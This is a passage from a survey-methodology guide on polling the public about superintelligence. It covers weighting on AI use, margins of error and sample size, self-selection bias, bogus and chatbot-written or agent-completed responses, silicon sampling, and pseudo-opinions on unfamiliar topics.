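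Ordinary weighting corrects part of the problem, because AI use is related to age and education. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of American adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that, among workers, 46% of those with a bachelor's degree used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those who had at most finished high school. Weighting on age and education therefore fixes a sample that has too many AI users only because it has too many young graduates. It does not correct for 70-year-olds in an online panel who are unusually keen on AI for their age.

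### The variables AI polls use

Five recent American polls on AI published the traits they weighted on. They are Pew's survey of June 2026, the Annenberg poll, a March poll by Ipsos (2026), a June poll of likely voters in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a think tank on AI policy, and a 2025 poll on pausing AI that outperforms humans, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. All five list age, sex, race and education, and none lists AI use. They differ on the rest:

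| Poll | Region | Income | 2024 vote | Party | Internet use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Ipsos | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | yes | – | – | – | – |
| AIPI | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Verasight | yes | yes | – | – | – |

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the results of a poll on superhuman AI published by the Future of Life Institute, states that the firm weighted the sample to represent the national population but not which traits it used. The omission matters because daily AI users were among the groups most favourable to unrestricted development, with 39% supporting it.

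Good population figures exist for most of the traits in the table. Age, sex, race, education and region come from the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. Pew uses official election results for past vote, and checks a national register to see whether panelists who say they voted actually did. Its figures for party, religion and frequency of internet use come from its own yearly survey of randomly chosen addresses.

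Past vote and party are worth including in the weights because opinion on AI has become somewhat partisan. In the Annenberg poll, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A sample with five points too many Democrats and five too few Republicans would therefore overstate that view by 0.05 × 24, or 1.2 points. However, YouGov warns against weighting on people's current party because loyalties shift and last year's figure may be out of date. It prefers to use what its panelists reported at the time of the last election.

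There is less reason to weight by internet use than there once was, because few American adults are still offline. Rethink Priorities reweighted its 2023 poll to include how often people used the internet and got nearly the same results, although infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI.

### Whether to weight on AI use

The difficulty with weighting on AI use is finding a reliable population figure. Several surveys from February and March 2026 produced very different ones:

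- 24% of adults used chatbots daily and 51% did not use them, in Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026).
- 22% had used or interacted with AI almost every day in the past month and 16% never had, in the Annenberg poll.
- 23% used AI regularly and 63% had used it at some point, according to YouGov (2026).
- 52% had used a major AI platform in the past week, according to the survey firm SSRS (2026).

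The share of non-users depends heavily on whether the question is about chatbots or about any contact with AI. The share of frequent users varies much less and is a little under a quarter in three of the four surveys, so it is the better weighting target. A pollster who uses it should ask the question with the same wording that produced the figure.

Official statistics don't yet provide a good target for weighting people by AI use. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in a survey of about 30,000 households, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) describes as experimental. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) gives a headline result of 57%, but this is the share of adults who said anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so it can't serve as a target for individuals. It also came out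 ten months after the interviews, a long delay when AI use is spreading so fast. Pew's figure for ChatGPT use, for example, rose from 34% to 44% in a year, though the wording changed slightly. Epoch AI's October 2026 poll, on a probability-based panel, is the first of a monthly series and may become the most current source.

All these figures come from surveys that may themselves attract too many AI users. But a somewhat inaccurate target can still reduce the error. With the 25-point gap in opinion from the invented example, a target five points too high would leave an error of 1.25 points, down from the original five. If the sample already had the right share of frequent users, the same target would introduce an error.

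Even if the target for AI use is exactly right, weighting on it cannot make up for the wary people whom online polls miss, because it doesn't distinguish non-users who distrust AI from those who are indifferent to it. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten people who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, with worries about privacy and accuracy next.

Pollsters should ask about AI use in every poll on superintelligence and publish the main result both with and without weighting for it. If the two figures are within a point of each other, the choice hardly matters, but if they are five points apart, a client should quote them together.

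## Deciding how many people to interview

Weighting makes a poll less precise, so a client has to allow for it when deciding how many interviews to buy. The usual measure of precision is the margin of error, a range that allows for chance in which people the pollster happened to reach. At 95% confidence, the normal standard, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(D × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of interviews, p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, and D is the design effect. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The margin is widest, at 0.98 × √(D / n), when opinion splits evenly, and pollsters usually quote that value. For an answer that only 10% of people give, the margin is 0.6 times as wide.

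Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews. With no design effect, 1,000 interviews give a margin of 3.1 points and 4,000 give 1.5. The size of the country doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 interviews measure opinion in the United States as precisely as in Ohio. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares this to tasting soup. A spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred, and random selection is the poll's equivalent of stirring.

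### Three published margins

Three recent American polls on AI show how differently pollsters report their precision.

- Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, published by the Future of Life Institute, states 2.2 points for 2,000 interviews. The formula gives 0.98 × √(1 / 2,000) = 2.2, so the stated margin includes no design effect.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center states 3.5 points for 1,330 interviews and a design effect of 1.68. The formula agrees: 0.98 × √(1.68 / 1,330) = 3.5.
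- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll from September, states 2.5 points for 2,051 interviews. It gives no design effect, but one can work backwards: (0.025 / 0.98)² × 2,051 is about 1.3.

Bryson Gillette weighted its sample, so its design effect must have been above 1. Its margin would be 2.5 points with the CBS design effect and 2.8 with Annenberg's. A few tenths of a point rarely matter to a headline, but a reader who trusted the stated margins would think the Bryson Gillette poll more precise than the slightly larger CBS one, when the only visible reason for CBS's wider margin is that it allowed for weighting. Annenberg's margin is the widest of the three partly because it had the fewest interviews and partly because its margin includes the full effect of weighting.

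*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, requires pollsters who use random samples to say whether their margin of error allows for the design effect. Those who use other samples may give a measure of precision only if they define it and describe the underlying model in detail. CBS News gives its margin of error of 2.5 points in a single sentence, although YouGov draws on an opt-in panel.

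Even a correctly calculated margin of error accounts only for chance. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the real margin at about double the reported one, because polls also miss some people, fail to get answers from others and ask questions that respondents misunderstand. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, by the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris, tests this on 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025. About 23% missed the result by more than their theoretical margin, when chance alone would produce 5%. A poll of all adults about superintelligence avoids one source of error in that figure, predicting who will vote, but is still subject to the others.

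Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a total margin of error that accounts for these problems. When they assumed nothing about how nonrespondents would have answered, a poll with a reported margin of about 3 points had a total margin of about 49. A margin that wide is of little use to a client, but it shows how heavily polls rely on the assumption that people who respond resemble those who don't.

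### Comparing groups, wordings and dates

A poll's headline margin of error applies only to the whole sample. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, so a poll of 1,000 should contain around 200 of them. The margin for that group is 0.98 × √(1 / 200), or 6.9 points, and a design effect of 1.5 raises it to 8.5. Even a large survey can be imprecise about young people, because they reply less often. In its five-month survey of 5,511 people, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 229 men and 299 women aged 18 to 29, with margins of 8.0 and 7.1 points.

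The Annenberg poll included only 115 independents, 72% of whom thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Given the poll's overall design effect, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 points, so the true share could be from 61% to 83%. That range is too wide to show whether independents think like Democrats (77%) or fall midway between the parties.

A client who needs precise figures for a small group can pay for extra interviews with that group alone. The pollster then weights the group back down to its true share in the national result. With a design effect of 1.5, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 580 interviews. An ordinary national sample would need about 2,900 people to include that many adults under 30. Adding 380 young adults to a sample of 1,000 reaches the same number with less than half the total interviews.

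Comparing two results takes more interviews than estimating one, because both figures vary by chance. The margin on the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Annenberg interviewed its respondents in two batches of 659 and 671, with margins of 5.0 and 4.9 points. If it had tried a different wording on each batch, the answers would have needed to differ by √(5.0² + 4.9²), or 7.0 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. With two groups of 1,000 and a design effect of 1.5, they would need to differ by 5.4 points.

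This threshold is too low for planning a split-sample experiment, in which random parts of a sample get different versions of a question. If a new wording moves opinion by 5.4 points, about half of such experiments will find a smaller gap and miss the effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect. With 1,000 people per version, they have that chance only if the effect is at least about 7.7 points. To detect a 5-point effect as reliably, they need about 2,350 people per version.

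The same arithmetic applies to changes over time. If two polls of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.5 show opposition to superintelligence rising from 50% to 54%, a newspaper could not safely report that opposition had grown, because chance could explain a difference of up to 5.4 points. A monthly poll can detect smaller changes by combining months. Two three-month blocks, with 3,000 interviews in each, need to differ by only 3.1 points.

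A lead within a single poll is also less certain than the stated margin of error suggests. According to an Associated Press explainer in Dawn, the margin on the gap between two candidates is about double the stated one, because a respondent who switches from one to the other changes both figures. So if a poll with a stated margin of 3 points finds that 45% want a ban and 41% oppose one, the 4-point lead could be due to chance.

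### Why a large sample does not cure self-selection

All of these calculations assume random selection. Meng derived an identity for the error of any unweighted sample, random or not:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when people split evenly on a yes-or-no question. The most important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between taking part in the survey and holding a particular opinion. If people who want superintelligence are more likely than others to take part, ρ is positive and the survey overstates support.

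Random selection keeps ρ to around 1/√N, which is about 0.00006 for American adults. This cancels the effect of N, so the size of the country doesn't affect an ordinary margin of error. When people select themselves, nothing keeps ρ that small, and for any given ρ the error grows with the population.

Meng uses the identity to derive an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same expected error. It is approximately n / (N − n) divided by ρ². *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this differs from the effective sample size pollsters normally calculate from their weights, which counts the precision lost to weighting but not the bias that remains. Meng estimated that ρ for Trump voters in a large 2016 election study was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be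 about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Tegmark's 2017 open survey had 14,866 respondents. To apply the formula, we treat them all as American adults, take the country's adult population to be 255 million, and suppose that it splits evenly on whether superintelligence should exist. We also have to assume a value for ρ, here 0.001, because nobody can measure ρ without knowing the true answer.

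- effective sample size: 14,866 / 254,985,134 / 0.001² = 58
- error: 0.001 × √(254,985,134 / 14,866) × 0.5 = 6.5 points
- margin of error by the usual formula: 0.98 × √(1 / 14,866) = 0.8 points

A correlation of 0.001 here means that 6.6 of every 100,000 people who want superintelligence filled in the form, compared with 5.1 of every 100,000 who don't. The Literary Digest poll was more lopsided than this, and readers of a book about superintelligence could easily be too. If ρ were 0.002, the survey would be as accurate as 15 random interviews and be wrong by 13 points. At 0.0005, it would be as accurate as 233 and be wrong by 3.3 points. Meng's 0.005 would be extreme here, because with so small a fraction of the country responding, ρ can't exceed about 0.0076, its value if every respondent gave the same answer.

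If another 14,866 people with the same leanings had filled in the form, the error would still have been 6.5 points, but the usual margin of error would have shrunk to 0.6. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Professional samples can have the same problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's method to a 60,000-person study of the 2024 presidential election, for which YouGov had matched respondents to the adult population. Before weighting, the study understated Donald Trump's share of the vote. Its 4,222 interviews in Texas were as accurate as a random sample of 19 people, and its 88 interviews in Wyoming were as accurate as a random sample of 17. The study's final weights removed most of the error, but they used the election result.

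### The vaccination surveys of 2021

The best-known demonstration comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Three surveys asked American adults whether they had had a first dose of vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, compared the surveys with the count.

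| Survey | Interviews | Design effect | Margin by the formula | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 1.4–1.5 | 0.2 points | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 4.4–4.8 | 0.8 points | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 1.1–1.2 | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% range contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size for estimating the national vaccination rate was below 10. The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate was at least 14 points too high.

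The small survey's advantage was in recruitment. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey invited only Facebook users and did not weight on education or race, which left people without a degree underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau weighted on both traits and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May, so poor weighting can't be the whole explanation. The Bureau had sent invitations only by text and email, to the roughly 81% of households for which it had contact details.

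Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, and one with about 2,700 still overstated it by 14.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), the Facebook survey's designers, replied to an earlier version of the American study in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination but said they had chosen its size to spot local outbreaks and follow trends. A survey that is always ten points too high can still show which states are ahead. In their simulation, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as their survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also noted that Meng's method attributes every error to selection,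 although some respondents may have misreported whether they were vaccinated.

A sample's worth does depend on its use, but for a poll whose main product is one national percentage, the low figure is the relevant one. A large opt-in sample might still be useful for tracking opinion on superintelligence, but only if its bias stays constant. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so anyone who relied on it for the trend would have thought vaccination was spreading faster than it was.

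### How many interviews to buy

With a typical design effect of 1.5, different sample sizes give these margins:

| Interviews | National figure | Group that makes up a fifth of the sample | Change between two polls of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.4 points | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 8.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 6.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 4,000 | 1.9 points | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |

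For a single national figure, 1,000 to 1,500 interviews are enough. If about 65% of the public wants a ban on superintelligence, a poll of that size will show a clear majority. If support is close to half, no affordable poll can establish whether a majority wants a ban. A pollster would need about 14,400 interviews to tell 51% from 50%, and a selection error of one or two points would still hide the difference. Once a poll has 2,000 interviews, extra money is usually better spent on recruiting people who are hard to reach.

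A client who wants to compare groups should start with the smallest group that matters and buy at least 400 interviews in it. The margin of error is about 6 points with 400 interviews and about 5 with 600. Percentages for groups of around 100 have margins of about 12 points and are safer left unpublished.

If the client wants to track opinion over time, the sample size depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Polls of 1,000 people are enough to confirm a 6-point jump after a dramatic event, but detecting a 3-point change takes about 3,200 interviews per poll. Whatever the size, the client should keep the same panel, weights and wording from one poll to the next.

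## Keeping out false, careless and machine-written answers

Pollsters calculate a margin of error on the assumption that each interview records what a real person thinks. In online polls, this assumption can fail in three ways. Some people click through without reading, or lie about who they are, to earn the reward. Others are who they say they are but have a chatbot write their answers. And some "respondents" are programs that complete the whole questionnaire. A check that catches a careless person may miss a program, and vice versa, though news stories often call all three problems "bots".

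### People who answer for the reward

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) looked for bogus respondents in more than 60,000 online interviews from spring 2019, at least 10,000 from each of six sources. It counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly wrote answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything.

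| Source | Bogus interviews |
|---|---|
| A crowdsourcing site, where people do small online tasks for pay | 7% |
| Three opt-in samples | 4%, 6% and 6% |
| Two panels recruited from random addresses | 1% and 1% |

Some written answers were plainly false. Asked what leaders in Washington should get done, some people on the crowdsourcing site pasted in biographies of George Washington, which they had evidently found by typing the question into a search engine. Others wrote "Great product", an answer suited to market research.

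The bogus respondents favoured positive answers, which can bias results in one direction, whereas random clicking mostly adds noise. Of these respondents, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, though the two rarely appeal to the same people. Removing them lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 points in each opt-in sample and 4 points on the crowdsourcing site, but made no difference in the address-recruited panels.

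The usual checks caught few of the bogus respondents. Of these respondents, 84% passed a trap question that tested attention by telling them to choose "Silver", and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

Bogus respondents are also concentrated in particular groups. In the 2019 interviews, 30% of them said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. Some may claim to be young or Hispanic to qualify for more surveys, and others may click "yes" when asked. Kennedy showed in *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, a lecture on Pew's 2021 comparison of six samples, that 27% of opt-in respondents aged 18 to 34 claimed to have served in the military. The figure was 7% in the address-recruited panels, and the true figure is 4%. Weighting can't correct this, because it relies on people describing themselves truthfully. A pollster short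 of young adults would give extra weight to people who may not be young.

### Why rare opinions come out too high

A little algebra shows which results to distrust. Let t be the true percentage who would say yes, b the bogus share of the sample, and y the percentage of bogus respondents who say yes. Then:

reported percentage = (1 − b) × t + b × y

Suppose 6% of a poll's respondents are bogus and 80% of them say yes. If 65% of the public wants to ban superintelligence, the poll will show 0.94 × 65 + 0.06 × 80 = 65.9%, which is less than one point too high. But if only 2% of the public holds an extreme view, the poll will show 6.7%, more than three times the true figure.

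The best-known case is a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. A month later, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its own panel the identical question, and only 3% of the under-30s agreed (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*). If bogus answers explain the whole gap and 80% of bogus respondents agreed, about 22% of the "young adults" in the first poll were bogus. That share is plausible, because in an earlier Pew test 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic.

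The political scientist John Sides (2024) argued in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that one bad result about a small group doesn't discredit every opt-in poll, and pointed out that YouGov is one of the better opt-in pollsters. Pew takes much the same view. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who led the 2019 study, accepts that both kinds of poll can give similar results when they measure all adults' opinions on something like the president's performance.

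Bogus answers can distort the results of a yes-or-no question such as "Will AI cause human extinction within ten years?" much more. Suppose 10% of the public would truly say yes. If 6% of the sample were bogus, the poll would report 14%. If 22% of the under-30s in the sample were bogus, it would report 25% for that group, and a newspaper could announce that one young adult in four expects AI to wipe out humanity. The apparent difference between young and old would also be false.

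These errors don't consistently favour either side of the AI debate. Someone who says yes to everything inflates support for a ban in one question and for building superintelligence in the next. A pollster can look for such respondents by asking both questions and closely checking the answers of anyone who strongly favours both.

### Answers written with a chatbot

An honest panel member may still get help from a language model with a question like "In your own words, what worries you about AI?" *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of research participants surveyed said they had used language models on such questions. Fewer than 10% did so very frequently, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of what appears to be the same survey, of about 800 people on Prolific. The most common reason for using them was needing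 help to express a thought.

The share of chatbot-assisted answers depends heavily on the website used to recruit respondents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that it ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, though the study had only 250 respondents in all.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that chatbot text varies less than people's own writing, so it hides the range of opinion. In a poll about AI, the "worries" may also come from whatever the chatbot's developer trained it to write. The damage to most polls is probably small, because ticking a box takes less effort than consulting a chatbot. But some web browsers now include an AI agent that can finish a questionnaire on request. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?*,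 from a survey researcher's newsletter, describes a tired store manager who answers the first few questions and hands the rest to an agent. Identity checks won't catch this, because the manager is a real person with a real account.

Kennedy concedes that members of Pew's probability-based panel could also use AI to answer surveys, but they have little to gain. They take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so cheating would earn them perhaps $22 a month. In Kennedy's example, someone running five automated accounts on opt-in sites could make $30,000 a month if each account took 200 one-dollar surveys a day.

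The New Instruments newsletter proposes making it less work to answer honestly than to use a chatbot, for example by asking for two or three words instead of a paragraph. Rilla and colleagues say that asking people not to use a chatbot and blocking copy-and-paste both help somewhat. In one study they cite, up to 24% of participants used a chatbot after being asked not to.

### Programs that complete whole surveys

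In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper warning of a "potential existential threat" to online surveys. A program Westwood built passed 99.8% of attention checks. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven major polls before the 2024 election.

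Those polls were very close. In a poll of 1,000 people where 65% want a ban on superintelligence, someone would have to add 300 fake interviews opposing the ban to erase the majority. Small groups are easier to distort. Adding 20 fakes who all give the same answer to a group of 200 evenly divided young adults would move that group's result by about 4.5 points.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood's paper proved much less than its title suggests. Completing a survey from a supplied link does not show that a program can join a panel, keep up a believable identity for months and go unnoticed. Firms such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's device, history and behaviour, and look for accounts that act alike. The reply also objects that nobody can check the result because Westwood withheld the program's code. One author works for Prolific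 and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026.

Their argument is convincing for firms that run their own panels, but less so for marketplaces, which may know little about the people their suppliers send.

Before the reply, Westwood and Samuel Frederick had offered field evidence in a 2026 letter that called contamination "real and substantial". They audited one platform by checking how fast people typed and whether they pasted text. Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter gave neither the questionnaire nor the sampling method, and that the pair apparently hadn't first taken the usual steps to discourage chatbot use. Skipping those steps would inflate the rate. An auditor also can't tell from pasted text whether a program took the whole survey or a person used a chatbot for one answer.

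To design a better test, researchers need to know how often real people look like machines. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the humans failed them, and the researchers kept the five that worked best.

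| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, so the platform figures have margins of error of roughly 3 to 10 points, and Prolific's rate could be the same as the rate among people tested in person. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk, however, is far too wide to be due to chance. Some failures will be people pasting text.

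Respondents who had failed a test rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical, giving it an average of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for everyone else. If they also view AI in general more positively, including them would make the public seem more supportive of superintelligence than it is.

One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while the survey paid only $1. That would deter anyone trying to make money, but perhaps not someone who wanted to change the result. Three hundred such interviews would cost about $1,900, which a campaign with a stake in AI policy could easily afford. The obstacle would be getting 300 accounts into the panel, which Rothschild and colleagues say nobody has shown to be possible.

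A study paid for by Prolific found much less contamination. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders can't test the detector. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, which a nationally representative poll could not do.

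Rothschild and colleagues want research on whether agents can keep accounts in real panels, in large enough numbers to change results. A panel firm could let outside researchers plant agents in its panel without warning its fraud team, then publish how many still had accounts after six months. Someone would have to repeat the test regularly because the agents keep improving.

For now, dishonest people are probably the larger problem. Westwood agrees that the most common fraud still comes from people rushing for the reward, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts that looked automated. When shown pictures of things such as an eggplant, 96% of the suspect respondents used the Indian English name ("brinjal" for the eggplant). Litman's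 team then interviewed some of them by video and found people abroad posing as Americans for the money.

### Silicon sampling

Some companies now poll language models instead of people, a practice called silicon sampling. The pollster describes a person to the model (a 58-year-old Republican woman in Ohio, say), asks how that person would answer, and repeats this for as many invented people as the client wants. The idea dates from a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who found that an early model could roughly reproduce how various groups had answered real surveys. But Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that the simulated answers varied too little and that the relationships between opinions were often wrong.

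Pew has tested how well simulated answers work, but it refuses to use them as a measure of what the public thinks. Kennedy objects on scientific grounds that the models stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate how much people disagree. Kennedy also objects on principle that a poll exists to give people a say, and better models wouldn't remove that objection.

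Superintelligence is a particularly bad subject for silicon sampling. Opinion is changing, and a model trained before the latest news has no data on its effect. The client would also be relying on an AI company's product to measure public opinion of such products. Simulated answers are not public opinion, but they may have some use in testing draft questions, which *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) investigates.

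### What to ask the polling firm

The most effective safeguard is a panel that nobody can volunteer for, since a fraudster can't arrange to receive a randomly addressed letter. A client who buys an opt-in sample should get written answers to these questions:

- How does the firm know that each member is a real person with one account, and how many surveys may a member take each month?
- Will any respondents come from other suppliers, and do the same checks apply to them?
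- Which checks will it run besides speed and a trap question, and how often do real people fail them?
- How many interviews did it remove, for what reasons, and what was the main result before and after?
- Will it guarantee that no answers are simulated?

Survey firms' descriptions of their own defences are useful, but they don't show how well those defences work. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists a verified American mobile number, a match with public records and consistent answers from one survey to the next. These measures are sensible, but 9 of the 105 Verasight respondents in the study by Zhang and colleagues failed at least one detection test.

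The questionnaire can help catch bad answers. An impossible claim, such as having bought a private jet in the past week, exposes people who tick everything, and one question that asks for a short written answer exposes people who aren't reading. The firm should generally require more than one sign of trouble before removing anyone, because honest people have lapses of attention. If less educated or less patient people fail these checks more often, strict screening also makes the sample less representative of the country.

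Running a small probability sample alongside the opt-in one can also expose bad data, according to SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*. A client whose opt-in poll finds that a quarter of young adults expect extinction within ten years should at least put the same question to a probability-based panel before telling the press.

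## Asking about a technology most people know little about

A pollster can reach the right people and keep out bots but still record opinions that respondents didn't hold before the interview. Political scientists call these non-attitudes, and a poll about superintelligence is likely to collect many of them because the subject is new to many respondents.

### Converse's unstable voters

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had all answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. The national totals barely changed, so switches in opposite directions must have cancelled out. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958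 answers did. If people had gradually been changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better.

Converse concluded that some people had a fixed opinion and most of the rest answered at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is:

s + (1 − s) / 2

For that to equal 13 in 20, or 65%, s must be 30%. Converse's best evidence came from a question on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. If he was right, people who had switched sides between 1956 and 1958 should have answered at random in 1960, and their answers were almost exactly random. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. Other questions fitted the theory less well, and he acknowledged that a few people had truly changed their minds.

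By the same logic, a poll could find 65% support for banning superintelligence when only 30% of respondents firmly want a ban and the other 70% are guessing, with half of them choosing the ban (30 + 35 = 65). This is an extreme case, but getting 65% again the next month wouldn't rule it out, because Converse's totals were steady too.

Critics reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review prepared for the National Academy of Sciences, describes the dispute. Christopher Achen, for example, argued that people had stable opinions, which vague questions measured badly. Converse could partly answer this, because people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions. Smith found substantial evidence for hidden non-attitudes but thought Converse had divided people too sharply into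 those with views and those without, since many people have weak or half-formed opinions.

### Opinions on a law that didn't exist

George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati and his colleagues tested for non-attitudes more directly. They asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up. A third of the sample took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). In one of his experiments, adding the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share giving an opinion from 24% to 4%, HuffPost reports.

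HuffPost and YouGov repeated the experiment online while Barack Obama was president. When "unsure" was one of the answer choices, 15% gave an opinion. They told other respondents that Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed the idea to Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. A poll question about superintelligence that names a politician may therefore mostly measure opinions of that politician.

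People asked about an unfamiliar subject often guess from the words in the question. Smith describes a survey by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure law about bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have assumed that it would control inflation and supported it for that reason.

In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,288 members of a German online panel whether their opinion of each of six invented organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. They offered a random half of the respondents a "don't know" button, while the others could only skip the question.

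| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" | Gave an opinion, "don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 64% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert-Schmaar Foundation | 39% | 8% |

More people had an opinion about something when its name was more suggestive, but they formed that opinion without puzzling over what the name meant. The average answer took about three seconds, and quick answers were more likely than slow ones to be pseudo-opinions. Opinions of the Environmental Court were about four to one in favour, so these answers don't cancel out as random ones would. "Superintelligence" is a suggestive name too, and someone who has never heard the word could decide just as quickly that more intelligence sounds good, or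 that it sounds like a film about killer robots.

### Nuclear power

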